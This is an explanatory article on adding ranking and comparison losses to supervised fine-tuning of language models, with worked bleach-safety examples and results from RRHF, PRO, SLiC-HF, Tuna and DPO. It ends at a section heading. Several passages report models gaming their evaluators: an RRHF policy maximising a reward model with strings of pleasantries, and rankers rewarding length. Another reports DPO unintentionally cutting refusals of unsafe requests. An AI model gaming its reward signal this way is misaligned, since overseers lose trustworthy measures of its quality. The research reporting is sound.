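# Ranking and comparison tasks as auxiliary training signals in the supervised alignment of language models

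## What does adding a ranking or comparison task to supervised fine-tuning mean?

Pretraining on a large body of text teaches a language model to continue almost any passage. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model on questions paired with answers until it reproduces those answers token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). Developers use SFT to turn a text-completion program into one that answers questions. When they choose the answers carefully, SFT also serves alignment, the effort to make a model behave as people want.

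An SFT dataset contains good answers for the model to imitate, but no worse answers to compare them with and no explanation of what makes them good. Several research groups have therefore added a second task, in which the model learns to rank several answers, match answers with their questions, pick the better of two answers, or check and criticise a single answer. An auxiliary signal is any loss or task of this kind, added to SFT in the hope that the model will write better answers.

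For example, suppose a user asks, "Is it safe to mix bleach and vinegar?", and three answers are ranked A, B, C from best to worst.

| Answer | Text | Mean log-probability per token |
|---|---|---|
| A | "No. The two react and release chlorine gas, which is poisonous." | -1.2 |
| B | "It is best to be careful with cleaning products." | -0.9 |
| C | "Yes, the two are safe to combine." | -1.0 |

The figures are invented and describe a model before any training on this question. A mean of -1.2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.30 for each token of answer A, compared with 0.41 for B and 0.37 for C. The model assigns the correct warning a lower probability per token than either the evasion or the dangerous falsehood.

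### The supervised loss and what it leaves out

Write x for the question and y for an answer of m tokens. The SFT loss is the token-level cross-entropy:

L_SFT = -(1/m) · Σ_t log P_θ(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here P_θ is the probability that the model, with parameters θ, assigns to the next token given the question and the earlier tokens of the answer. Those earlier tokens come from the given answer even where the model would have written something else, which is called teacher forcing, as Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024) explain in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*. With answer A as the target, the loss starts at 1.2 and falls as A becomes more probable. The loss normally covers only the answer's tokens. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) describes this convention and tests other weightings of question and answer tokens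 in 525 trained models, but changing the weights does not add a worse answer to the data.

That absence is the usual argument for an auxiliary signal. *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024) notes that SFT teaches the model only what a good answer is, because it uses no negative examples. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) argue in *ORPO* that cross-entropy gives no direct penalty to tokens outside the target answer. It does lower their combined probability, since the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, but it does not distinguish good alternatives from bad ones. Suppose that at the first position the model gives "No" a probability of 0.4, and "Yes" and "Never" 0.2 each. One step of training on answer A pushes the model's raw scores for "Yes" and "Never" down equally, although "Never" could open an answer as good as A, and "Yes" opens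 C. The later tokens of C do not occur in the training data, so how their probabilities change depends on how the update to the model's parameters generalises.

Supervised fine-tuning on good answers can also make bad answers more likely. In a pilot experiment, Hong and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small language model, only on the preferred answers in HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations in which people marked the better of two replies. The log-probabilities of the rejected replies, which the model never trained on, rose along with those of the preferred replies, and some rejected replies ended up more probable than the preferred ones. The experiment covers only one small model and one dataset, but the result is unsurprising because both replies in a pair continue the same conversation, and learning to produce dialogue on a topic makes most dialogue on that topic more likely.

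### Preference pairs and reward models

A preference pair is a question with two answers, one of them marked as better. It is commonly written (x, y_w, y_l), for the question, the winning answer and the losing answer. Ranking three answers A, B, C from best to worst yields three such pairs: A over B, A over C and B over C. The marks can come from people or from another model. *Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses both HH-RLHF, which has about 170,000 dialogues marked by people, and UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 rated four language models' answers to 64,000 prompts for helpfulness, instruction-following, truthfulness and honesty.

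Most methods that learn from such pairs rest on a statistical model of comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every item i a hidden score s_i and sets the probability that i beats j at

P(i ≻ j) = exp(s_i) / (exp(s_i) + exp(s_j)) = σ(s_i - s_j)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(-z)) turns any number into a probability. If A has a score of 2 and C a score of 0, A wins with probability 0.88. Scores of 102 and 100 would give the same 0.88, since only the difference enters. The formula also puts all answers on a single scale, so it has no room for a group of annotators who prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

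A reward model is a model that gives an answer a single numerical score, r(x, y), and it usually learns this score from preference pairs by minimising

L_RM = -log σ(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))

averaged over the data. With the scores just given, the pair A over C costs 0.13; with the two scores exchanged it would cost 2.13. The best-known use of a reward model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the policy, the model in its role as writer of answers, produces answers, receives their scores and changes so as to earn higher ones. A reward model can also sort existing answers, and several of the rankings in later experiments come from one.

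Imitation can also help train a model to judge answers. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2023) report in *A Survey of Large Language Models* that some developers add a language-modelling loss on the preferred answer when they train a reward model, because it reduces overfitting. Imitation is the auxiliary task in that setup, the reverse of adding a ranking or comparison task to SFT.

### The combined loss

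Adding an auxiliary signal to SFT means, in its general form, minimising

L = L_SFT + λ·L_aux

The mixing weight λ multiplies the auxiliary loss. At λ = 0, training is plain SFT, and as λ grows, the added task has more influence on each parameter update. ORPO has this form, with a loss on the relative odds of the two answers as L_aux. Hong and colleagues set λ between 0.1 and 0.25 for their three larger models.

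Other papers put λ on the supervised loss instead. *CycleAlign* (Hong, Tu and colleagues, 2023) minimises L_rank + λ·L_SFT, with λ = 4 when there are three candidate answers. Dividing by 4 changes only the overall scale and gives L_SFT + 0.25·L_rank, so the ranking loss has a quarter of the supervised loss's weight. *RRHF* (2023), which introduced a widely used ranking loss, adds its two losses without any weight, but *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) writes the same method with a λ on the supervised loss. Even after conversion to the same form, equal weights can have different effects in two methods because the auxiliary losses have different scales.

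### Four kinds of added signal

L_aux can stand for quite different things. The table gives one training example of each and puts critique and verification in separate rows because their targets differ.

| Signal | Input to the model | What lowers the loss |
|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | The question | Higher probability for each token of A |
| Ranking loss | The question followed by A, by B and by C, in separate passes | A more probable than B and C, and B more probable than C |
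| Contrast between question-answer pairs | A after its own question, and A after another, such as "Is it safe to mix vinegar and water?" | A more probable after its own question than after the other |
| Judgment task | The question, A as answer 1, C as answer 2, and "Which answer is better?" | Higher probability for the token "1" |
| Verification task | The question, answer C, and "Is this answer correct?" | Higher probability for "No" |
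| Critique task | The question, answer C, and "What is right and wrong in this answer?" | Higher probability for each token of a critique, such as "This is wrong and dangerous: the mixture releases chlorine gas." |

A ranking loss uses the probabilities the model gives to several answers, and is low when better answers are more probable. In the example, two of the three pairs are in the wrong order because A is less probable than both B and C. Ranking accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the model gives the better answer the higher probability, so here it is one in three. Training with a ranking loss would raise A's probability relative to those of B and C.

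The contrast between question-answer pairs keeps the answer the same and changes the question. In *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) compute the probability of an output after its own instruction and after the other instructions in the batch, and penalise the model unless the output is most likely after its own instruction. Their stated aim is to stop the model from producing the same output whatever the instruction. Answer B is an example of this kind of output, because it would fit many questions about cleaning equally well. The method requires knowing which answer belongs to which question, but not how A, B and C rank.

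In a judgment task, the model compares answers by generating text. Lee and colleagues turn each preference pair into two training examples. One is ordinary SFT on the better answer. The other presents the question and both answers in a fixed template and trains the model to output a single token, the label of the better answer, optionally followed by a written reason. Both examples use the same cross-entropy loss, so only the data is new. The method has no explicit mixing weight λ, but the number of judgment examples and the way the training code averages the loss still determine how much the judgment task counts. If every token counts equally, a one-token label has 1/200 the weight of a 200-token answer.

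Verification and critique tasks also have text as their target, but they can be applied to a single answer. A verification task requires answers that are either right or wrong, so it suits mathematics better than advice. Answer C is plainly incorrect, but Answer B contains no false statement. Its fault is that it never mentions the gas, which a critique can point out but a label of "correct" or "incorrect" can't. A critique also takes more work to obtain, since a person or a model has to write it.

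Of these signals, only judgment tasks and critique or verification tasks prompt the model to assess answers. With a ranking loss or a contrast between question-answer pairs, the model receives questions and answers just as it does in SFT, with no information about their quality. The comparison happens in the loss, which is calculated from the model's output probabilities. Saying that a model "learns to compare answers" obscures this difference.

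CycleAlign uses both kinds of ranking. Hong and colleagues rank a small model's answers by the probabilities that model gives them, ask ChatGPT to rank the same answers, and keep the longest sequence on which the two orders agree. On the bleach question, the probabilities give B, C, A. If ChatGPT returned the correct order A, B, C, the longest shared sequence would be B, C, which leaves out A, the only safe answer. A single model can also give C a higher probability than A but name A as the better answer when asked. Judgment accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which a model names the better answer when asked, therefore has to be measured separately from ranking accuracy.

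### Where a standard survey puts these signals

Zhao and colleagues, whose survey had a major update in March 2026, place response ranking and instruction-response contrast under alignment without reinforcement learning. The primary objective in this category is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on well-chosen answers. Ranking losses such as RRHF's, and contrastive losses that separate matching from mismatched instructions and responses, are auxiliary objectives that improve learning from the same data. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, has its own heading. The division is sensible, since DPO's loss contains no supervised term and developers usually apply it after SFT has finished. The gap is narrow, though, because ORPO combines a preference loss and a supervised loss in one formula.

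The survey does not include judgment tasks among its auxiliary objectives. It covers critique under data collection, where models criticise and revise their own answers and the revised answers become training data. The survey thus treats critique as a way to produce better examples to imitate, and leaves open whether learning to write critiques would improve the model.

In a more recent survey, *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, Song (2026) objects to sorting methods by their losses, arguing that much of the literature does this while leaving the construction of the data implicit. Song instead divides the work into producing responses, evaluating preferences and turning the evaluations into a training signal. How the data are constructed matters for any claim that ranking helps. RRHF, for example, can draw its candidate answers from ChatGPT, GPT-4 and human writers as well as from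 the model being trained. If a model improves under RRHF, the gain may come from the ranking or simply from better answers, and separating the two requires a comparison with plain SFT on the same answers.

### Two effects to keep apart

An added task can affect a model's answers in two ways. One is a direct effect, where a model trained on judgments, for example, may write a better reply to the bleach question with no further step. Researchers can test for this effect by training the same base model on the same answers with and without the added task, then having an independent evaluator compare the two models' answers.

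The indirect effect comes from using the model as a judge. A model that has learned to pick the better of two answers can label new pairs, and those labels can train a policy whether or not learning to judge improved the model's own writing. Lee and colleagues build their method on this. After the judgment training, they make two copies of the model. One writes pairs of answers, the other, frozen, picks the better of each pair, and DPO updates the writer on those choices. The procedure is on-policy because the answers come from the current version of the model being trained. The frozen copy's usefulness depends on how accurately it judges these answers, and the way to test it is to swap in another judge while keeping the policy and its training the same. A win rate (the share of test questions on which an evaluator prefers a model's answer to a baseline's) measured at the end of the whole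 procedure combines the direct and indirect effects, so it can be high even if the direct effect is zero.

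## How does a loss that ranks answers work, and what has it gained over plain fine-tuning?

A ranking loss scores every answer using the model being trained. RRHF and most of its successors use the mean log-probability per token, written s_i for the i-th answer. For the bleach question, s_A = -1.2, s_B = -0.9 and s_C = -1.0. A sum would put long answers at a disadvantage because each additional token adds a negative number to the total. The score s_A is the SFT loss on A with its sign reversed, so a method that only raised s_A would be equivalent to SFT. A ranking loss differs from SFT in its effect on B and C.

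### RRHF: a hinge on each wrongly ordered pair

RRHF starts from several answers to each question and a quality score r_i for each answer, which can come from a reward model, from people or from ChatGPT. Its ranking loss is

L_rank = Σ_{r_i < r_j} max(0, s_i - s_j)

The sum runs over every pair in which answer j is better than answer i. The function max(0, z), known as a hinge, is zero while the better answer is the more probable one and grows with the gap when it isn't. Only the order of the quality scores enters the formula, so a narrow preference counts as much as a wide one. The three pairs of the example give:

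- A over B: max(0, -0.9 + 1.2) = 0.3
- A over C: max(0, -1.0 + 1.2) = 0.2
- B over C: max(0, -1.0 + 0.9) = 0

The ranking loss is 0.3 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.5. Each wrongly ordered pair pushes the better answer's score up and the worse answer's score down with equal force. A is the better answer in two such pairs, so the gradient pushes s_A up by two units and s_B and s_C down by one unit each. The push on the evasive B is the same as on the dangerous C because the model already ranks B above C, so that pair adds nothing to the gradient. Once A is more probable than both, even slightly, the loss is zero and the scores get no further push.

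RRHF then adds the supervised loss on the answer with the highest quality score, here A, so that L = L_rank + L_SFT. The sum has no mixing weight, but the supervised term is much larger because *RRHF* defines L_SFT as a total over tokens, while s_i is a mean. If A has 15 tokens, the supervised term starts at 18 and the ranking term at 0.5. Each token of A receives a push of 1 from the supervised term and 2/15, about 0.13, from the ranking term. As written, RRHF is therefore mostly SFT on the best available answer, with a small correction for order. Results got worse in preliminary trials that gave L_rank 10 or 100 times the weight.

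### PRO: choosing the best of what remains

Song, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, replaced the pairs with a series of choices. Preference Ranking Optimization (PRO) numbers the answers from the best, y_1, to the worst, y_n, and uses

L_rank = -Σ_{k=1}^{n-1} log [ exp(s_k) / Σ_{i=k}^{n} exp(s_i) ]

The fraction is a softmax, which turns a set of scores into shares that add up to one. At k = 1 the loss asks for a large share for the best answer among all n. It then drops that answer, asks for a large share for the second best among the rest, and continues until one answer is left. On the bleach question there are two steps:

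- A among A, B and C: -log(0.301 / (0.301 + 0.407 + 0.368)) = -log 0.280 ≈ 1.27
- B among B and C: -log(0.407 / (0.407 + 0.368)) = -log 0.525 ≈ 0.64

Before rounding, these add up to about 1.92. With two answers, the formula is the Bradley-Terry loss of a reward model, with s in place of r. With more than two, it has the form of the Plackett-Luce model, a standard statistical model of whole rankings.

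PRO's gradients push down only the dangerous answer, C, overall, whereas RRHF's push down the evasive answer, B, just as hard as C. In each step of PRO, the softmax pushes every answer down in proportion to its share and pushes the correct one up by a full unit. The first step pushes A up by 0.72, B down by 0.38 and C down by 0.34. The second pushes B up by 0.48 and C down by 0.48. Altogether, A goes up by 0.72, B goes up by 0.10 and C goes down by 0.82.

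PRO's loss also never reaches zero. Even if the model gave every token of A probability 1, so that s_A = 0, and the scores of B and C did not change, A's share in the first step would be only 0.56. Training therefore keeps pushing down the scores of the losing answers after the order is right, which can do harm that the supervised term has to limit.

The full loss is L = L_rank + λ·L_SFT, where L_SFT is the supervised loss on the best answer and λ = 0.05·(n - 1)² for a ranking of n answers. So λ is 0.05 for pairs and 0.2 for rankings of three. If L_SFT is a mean over tokens, the loss in the example is 1.92 + 0.2 × 1.2 = 2.16, most of it from the ranking term.

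Song and colleagues also scale each log-probability by the difference in reward between the answers, to penalise a much worse answer more than a slightly worse one. This scaling mattered little as long as the supervised term was present. Removing the scaling changed the final score by less than half a point out of 100, and raised it on one of the three training sets.

### Variants and what each one changes

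RRHF is content with any lead for the better answer. SLiC-HF, from Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, demands a lead of a given size, the margin δ:

L = max(0, δ - log P_θ(y_w | x) + log P_θ(y_l | x)) - λ·log P_θ(y_ref | x)

The mixing weight λ multiplies the supervised loss, whose target y_ref is either the dataset's answer or the best of the model's own samples. The log-probabilities are summed over the whole answer rather than averaged per token, and δ is 1. SLiC-HF gets its pairs by sampling eight answers from the fine-tuned model and running a knockout tournament in which a larger model picks the winner of each match.

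A margin can be constant or can grow with the difference in score or rank, as Winata and colleagues point out. *Tuna* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses a margin of 0.1 for each place between two answers in the ranking. On the bleach question, the loss is then 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 for A over B, 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 for A over C, and zero for B over C, because B's lead of 0.1 equals the margin. The total loss rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

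Tuna, though, mainly changes where the ranking comes from. It starts from Alpaca, which is Meta's LLaMA-7B after SFT on 52,000 instructions with answers by OpenAI's text-davinci-003. In the first stage, text-davinci-003 writes four more answers to each instruction, and these are ranked by the length-adjusted log-probabilities it assigned them. This assumes that a good copy of a teacher should also copy its relative preferences. In the second stage, the model in training writes four answers itself and GPT-4 ranks them. GPT-4 first decides whether the instruction is open-ended, then writes a reference answer, and then scores each candidate from 0 to 5 on three criteria, including accuracy and level of detail. Trained in this order, the model beat Alpaca on 86% of test questions, compared with 51% when the GPT-4 stage came first and the full set of teacher rankings second.

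CycleAlign keeps the RRHF or PRO loss but runs up to five rounds on each of 1,000 questions. In each round, ChatGPT ranks new answers and the model is trained further. Hong and colleagues put the order on which ChatGPT and the model being trained agree into ChatGPT's next prompt as a worked example, to keep its rankings accurate as the answers improve and become harder to tell apart.

A complete ranking may include distinctions that no one can justify. *RRescue* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) therefore ranks groups of answers and leaves the order within each group open. In its most detailed version, human answers come first, then model answers with the correct label, then model answers with a wrong label. The questions ask whether one sentence follows from another, and each answer gives a short explanation and a label, so sorting the answers takes no new human judgment. The formula in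 the paper looks like a misprint. Taken literally, it widens the lead in pairs that are already in order and ignores the wrongly ordered ones, but the accompanying discussion of violated pairs describes a hinge loss like RRHF's.

Preference-oriented supervised fine-tuning (PoFT), which Fan and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses ordinary SFT data, with only one answer per prompt. Its loss applies a Bradley-Terry comparison to two models' scores for the same answer, training one model to give the answer a higher probability than a fixed, already aligned model does. The gradient is the SFT gradient times σ(s_fixed - s_θ), where s_fixed and s_θ are the scores from the fixed model and the model in training. With s_θ = -1.2, this factor is 0.67 if the aligned model scores the answer at -0.5, but 0.14 if it scores it at -3. Answers that the aligned model scores low therefore have less influence on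 training, which is how PoFT discounts poor data. It does not teach the model that one answer is worse than another.

### Results against plain SFT

The table gives each method's headline comparison. Rewards are averages over test questions, and the reward scales of RRHF and PRO are unrelated.

| Method | Base model | Training data | SFT only | With ranking | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
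| RRHF | Alpaca-7B | HH-RLHF, plus four sampled answers per question | -1.46 | -1.03 | The reward model that ranked the training answers |
| PRO | LLaMA-7B | HH-RLHF pairs | 48.8 | 55.4 | A reward model with no part in the training |
| SLiC-HF | T5-Large, 770 million parameters | Reddit posts with summaries | 45% win rate against the reference summaries | 86% | The ranking model that labelled the pairs |
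| Tuna | Alpaca-7B | 52,000 instructions, four ranked answers each; GPT-4 ranks 13,000 of them | 31.4 on LMentry, a set of 25 simple language tasks | 34.7, and an 86% win rate against Alpaca on 80 open questions | LMentry's automatic scoring; GPT-4 for the open questions |
| RRescue | Llama-2-7B | About 2,000 examples from e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs with explanations | 77.5% correct | 82.9% correct | The dataset's correct labels |

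Every method beats its SFT baseline, but RRescue's advantage depends on having little data. Its lead over SFT shrank from 5.4 points to 1.9 with about 5,000 examples, and with about 20,000, SFT reached 87.9% and the best ranked version 88.0%. Wang and colleagues suggest that with more data, SFT exploits regularities in the test sentences that give away the label, and that ranking errors limit their method. In *RESCUE*, a later version of the paper, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) report that a ranked model won 47% of human comparisons with the SFT model, which they attribute to its better explanations.

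### Better answers, or the ranking term?

Most of these comparisons change both the training answers and the loss. RRHF's SFT baseline imitates the replies that people preferred in HH-RLHF. The RRHF model imitates the best of six candidates, four of them Alpaca's own, and also learns their order. Without L_rank, but with the supervised loss on the best candidate, the average reward is -1.14. Of the total gain of 0.43 over the baseline, 0.32 therefore comes with the better answers and 0.11 with the ranking loss. The baseline is weak, since Alpaca scored -1.18 before any of this training and SFT on the preferred replies made it worse. The 0.11 gain is probably real, because three repetitions of a similar RRHF run scored between -1.01 and -1.05.

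Changing the candidates had a larger effect than removing the loss. When the only candidates were the two replies from the dataset, training with the full RRHF loss raised the reward no higher than -1.31 for all three starting models. When the starting model supplied the samples, the trained model's average reward was within 0.1 of the average reward of the best candidate in its training data. *RRHF* concludes that the method teaches a model to produce in one attempt what it would otherwise get by sampling several answers and keeping the best.

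The PRO experiments allow the same calculation. Song and colleagues added a ChatGPT answer to each pair of answers in HH-RLHF, ranked all three with a reward model, and trained one model by supervised fine-tuning on the top answer alone.

| Training answers | SFT on the top answer | RRHF | DPO | PRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original pairs | 48.8 | 52.3 | 52.8 | 55.4 |
| Pairs plus an Alpaca answer | 57.7 | 55.4 | 59.3 | 58.7 |
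| Pairs plus a ChatGPT answer | 63.8 | 63.1 | 64.1 | 68.0 |

Training on the ChatGPT answers instead of the original pairs raises plain SFT's score by 15 points, and PRO's ranking loss adds another 4.1. With Alpaca's answers, the ranking loss adds only 1.1, so a developer who could fund only one improvement would have gained more from buying good answers than from ranking mediocre ones. RRHF scores slightly lower than SFT trained on the top answer in both extended sets, so its ranking term gained nothing in this replication once the baseline was trained on the same best answer.

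SLiC-HF reports a larger benefit from the ranking term. SFT on the reference summaries won 45% of comparisons with those references. Continued SFT on the best of eight samples raised the win rate to 65%, and using the ranking loss with the same best samples as supervised targets raised it to 86%. In a human evaluation of 100 posts, raters chose the SLiC-HF summary as the best of four in 73% of cases and the continued-SFT summary in 5%. SLiC-HF's summaries were longer, at about 38 words versus 28, but raters still preferred them when Zhao and colleagues compared summaries of similar length. This is the clearest evidence in this group that learning which answers are worse can improve writing beyond imitating the best ones, though it comes from a small model and a single task.

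Li and colleagues also tested whether more answers help without a ranking. They trained LLaMA by SFT on the original Alpaca answer and all four additional teacher answers. This model lost to plain Alpaca on the 80 open questions, 42% to 53%, whereas the first stage of Tuna, trained on the same answers in ranked order, beat plain Alpaca 68% to 27%. On Super Natural Instructions, a collection of 119 test tasks, the ranked model led the unranked one by 39.4 to 34.7 when the prompt contained only the instruction, but trailed it by 43.9 to 45.7 when the prompt also contained two worked examples. The number of answers therefore doesn't explain the whole gain. The experiment doesn't rule out that imitating only the best answer would have worked as well as ranking, because the unranked model was trained to imitate all five.

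Tuna's second stage comes closer to isolating the effect of ranking. The model generates the candidates, GPT-4 ranks them, and the supervised loss still uses the original text-davinci-003 answer, so the model has no better answer to imitate than before. It gained 1.7 points over Alpaca on Super Natural Instructions with the instruction alone, 2.1 with examples, and 0.8 on LMentry, and had a 74% win rate on the open questions. The ranking evidently helps here, although the model could not have supplied it itself.

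Much of the ranking seems unnecessary, though it is less clear how much of it a model needs. When Song and colleagues kept only the first step of PRO's loss, which picks the best of all three answers, the score fell by 0.6 points with Alpaca's answers and by 0.2 with ChatGPT's. In RRescue, with about 10,000 examples, ranking answers with correct labels above those with wrong ones gave 88.2% accuracy, compared with 87.3% for plain SFT and 85.0% for a complete ranking by GPT-3.5. When a ranking puts the worse of two answers of similar quality first, the loss trains the model to make the better one less probable.

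The worse answers do need variety, though. In one test, Song and colleagues added two more answers to each pair. Adding one from Alpaca and one from Curie, a weaker model, worked better than adding two from Alpaca. They attributed this to the greater diversity of the examples the model was trained to avoid.

CycleAlign's ablation tests the effect of the ranker's quality. With the PRO loss on Alpaca, CycleAlign scored 69.0, compared with 67.6 for PRO alone. It scored 66.9 when ChatGPT's prompt had no worked examples, so repeated ranking by itself did not beat PRO, although CycleAlign used far fewer questions. The cause of the larger gain over RRHF, from 63.1 to 68.4 on LLaMA, is hard to identify, because ChatGPT also writes a fresh answer for the supervised term and Hong and colleagues include no model trained on those answers alone.

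### When the evaluator also supplied the labels

When the same reward model ranks the training answers and scores the trained model, the scores can't reveal the reward model's own mistakes. RRHF has this design, and one of its experiments shows the danger. When the model sampled new answers throughout training and the reward model scored them, the average reward rose to 0.34, far above anything else in the paper, but the answers were a string of pleasantries about being glad to help. Adding a penalty for moving away from the original model restored sensible text and lowered the reward to -0.86.

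In RRHF's human evaluation, annotators chose its answers over the dataset's preferred replies in 59 cases, chose the replies in 11, and rated 30 as ties. Against proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF at the time, RRHF won 27 comparisons, lost 25 and tied 48. These results show that RRHF writes decent answers, but neither comparison includes an SFT model, so only the reward model's scores measure what the ranking term contributes.

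Song and colleagues used different reward models for labelling and scoring, which is better than using one for both, although two reward models can favour the same superficial features. Human annotators rated PRO less favourably than the automatic judges did. GPT-4 gave PRO 55% wins and 41% losses against the dataset's preferred replies, while human annotators gave it 22.5% wins, 21.25% losses and ties for the rest. Song and colleagues interpret both results as support for PRO, but its wins and losses in the human evaluation were nearly equal.

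Reward models can also rank methods in the opposite order from human raters. On the harmlessness questions of HH-RLHF, the reward model in the CycleAlign experiments scored CycleAlign 1.8 points below PRO, yet human raters preferred CycleAlign in 69% of cases and PRO in 22%. If a disagreement of this size is possible, the one-point differences between methods in these papers are weak evidence of which method is better.

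In Tuna, GPT-4 both ranked the training answers and judged the open questions. Li and colleagues also trained a small model to imitate GPT-4's rankings and used it to rank answers to all 52,000 instructions. A model trained on those rankings kept its 75% win rate with GPT-4 as judge, but fell below plain Alpaca on Super Natural Instructions. The small ranker had learned GPT-4's bias toward longer answers, and GPT-4 as judge apparently rewarded the result. Human raters did prefer Tuna to Alpaca on the same open questions, with mean scores of 3.8 and 2.1 out of 5, so the improvement there is not just an artefact of using GPT-4 as judge.

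RRescue avoids the problem by counting correct labels, but a fixed test can also miss flaws. Wang and colleagues also trained a model with the ranking loss alone to answer questions from ten documents, only one of which contained the answer. Average accuracy rose from 38.8% to 41.4%. Accuracy rose from 43% to 55% when the relevant document came last, but fell from 46% to 36% when it came first. Inspection showed that the model had learned to copy often from the last document, which the ranking happened to reward.

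### After 2023

Apart from PoFT, all of these methods date from 2023, and most of the experiments used 7-billion-parameter models that are weak by present standards. The baselines are also dated, since ChatGPT's answers counted as the ceiling for PRO and CycleAlign. The size of the gains is weak evidence of what the same losses would do for a current model whose SFT answers are already better than most rankers' alternatives.

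DPO and related methods have replaced other ranking losses for general preference learning, and developers now often use reinforcement learning where a program can check the answer. DPO was already competitive in the PRO experiments, where it was slightly ahead of PRO with Alpaca's answers and behind it elsewhere. DPO keeps the comparison but replaces the score s_i with how much training has raised the answer's log-probability relative to a frozen copy of the starting model. An answer that was improbable from the start, like the chlorine warning, is therefore compared by how much its log-probability has risen.

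*Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) returns to learning from whole rankings by treating DPO as the two-answer case of ranked choice models, a broader family that economists and statisticians use to describe how people pick and order options. The method accepts either a single best answer out of several or an ordered list of the top few. One version applies PRO's repeated softmax to DPO-style scores. Another, based on a Mallows model, uses only the answers' positions in the ranking, not the distances between their scores. The paper reports improvements over pairwise methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it. Both models had already gone through instruction training, so the experiments compare rankings with pairs but don't show how much either would add to SFT on the best answer.

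## Why can a ranking loss make answers worse, and how does the supervised loss prevent it?

A ranking loss depends only on the differences between scores, so it can fall while every answer becomes less likely. Suppose that training changes the mean log-probabilities of the three bleach answers like this:

| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A, the chlorine warning | -1.2 | -2.0 |
| B, the evasion | -0.9 | -2.1 |
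| C, the falsehood | -1.0 | -2.2 |

The order is now correct. RRHF's ranking term has dropped from 0.5 to 0 and PRO's from 1.92 to 1.65, but the probability of a typical token of A has also fallen, from 0.30 to 0.14. If A has 15 tokens, the whole answer has become about 160,000 times less likely. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so other answers must have gained what A, B and C lost, and the ranking loss doesn't include those other answers. The SFT term on A does penalize the drop in A's probability, rising from 1.2 to 2.0.

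*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives an even smaller example. A model can produce only three responses, a, b and c, whose true quality is 1, 0.5 and 0, and it starts with probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. The training data consist of one pair, a over b. DPO's loss reaches its minimum when b has probability zero, whatever the probability of a. A model that splits its answers evenly between a and c therefore minimizes the loss, but its average quality is 0.5, down from 0.675 before training. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) states as a theorem that the SFT loss approaches zero only if the preferred answer's probability approaches one, while DPO's loss can approach zero without this.

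### How the preferred answer loses probability

A ranking loss can make the preferred answer A less likely, even though its gradient pushes A up, because all answers depend on the same parameters and a change to one also affects others. Hong and colleagues found that training a model to imitate preferred replies made rejected ones more likely too. Similarly, pushing a rejected answer down can also make the preferred one less likely.

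The average log-probability of the preferred answers can fall during training even as the preference loss falls. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They consider it benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

Their first experiment removes almost every complication. Each prompt contains a statement, and the model replies with a single token to indicate whether it agrees. After one round of SFT on the preferred tokens, they trained each model with DPO on one prompt. The table gives the largest drop during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

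| Model | Preferred token | Rejected token | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Another spelling of "no", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other spellings of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |

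The change in the first row is harmless. In the other rows, the two tokens have similar meanings, and some of the probability went to tokens with the opposite meaning. A language model chooses its next token by comparing an internal vector for the text so far with a vector for every token in its vocabulary. DPO moves the internal vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. "No" and "Never" have much in common, presumably including denial. The subtraction cancels what they share, so the result can point towards "Yes" as easily as towards "No".

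For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = ⟨H_w, H_l⟩ - ‖H_w‖²

H_w is the sum of the internal vectors the model computes while processing the preferred answer, H_l is the same sum for the rejected answer, and ⟨ , ⟩ denotes the inner product. To test the CHES score, they trained models on sets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback with different CHES levels. Preferred answers lost more probability in sets with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring sets. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the losses.

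In their last experiment, they had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each answer a set of unsafe requests, sampling two answers per request. They marked refusals as better than compliance and used a reward model to break ties. Both models already refused most of these requests, so in over 70% of pairs both answers were refusals. DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate on the training requests from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, even though the training was meant only to make the models refuse. Refusal rates on held-out requests fell by similar amounts.

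A developer who samples answers from an already decent model will often get pairs like these, since both answers tend to be of the same kind. But the damage is not inevitable. DPO has improved general instruction-following in many models, and Razin and colleagues infer that displacement in that setting is often harmless.

### What the supervised term guarantees

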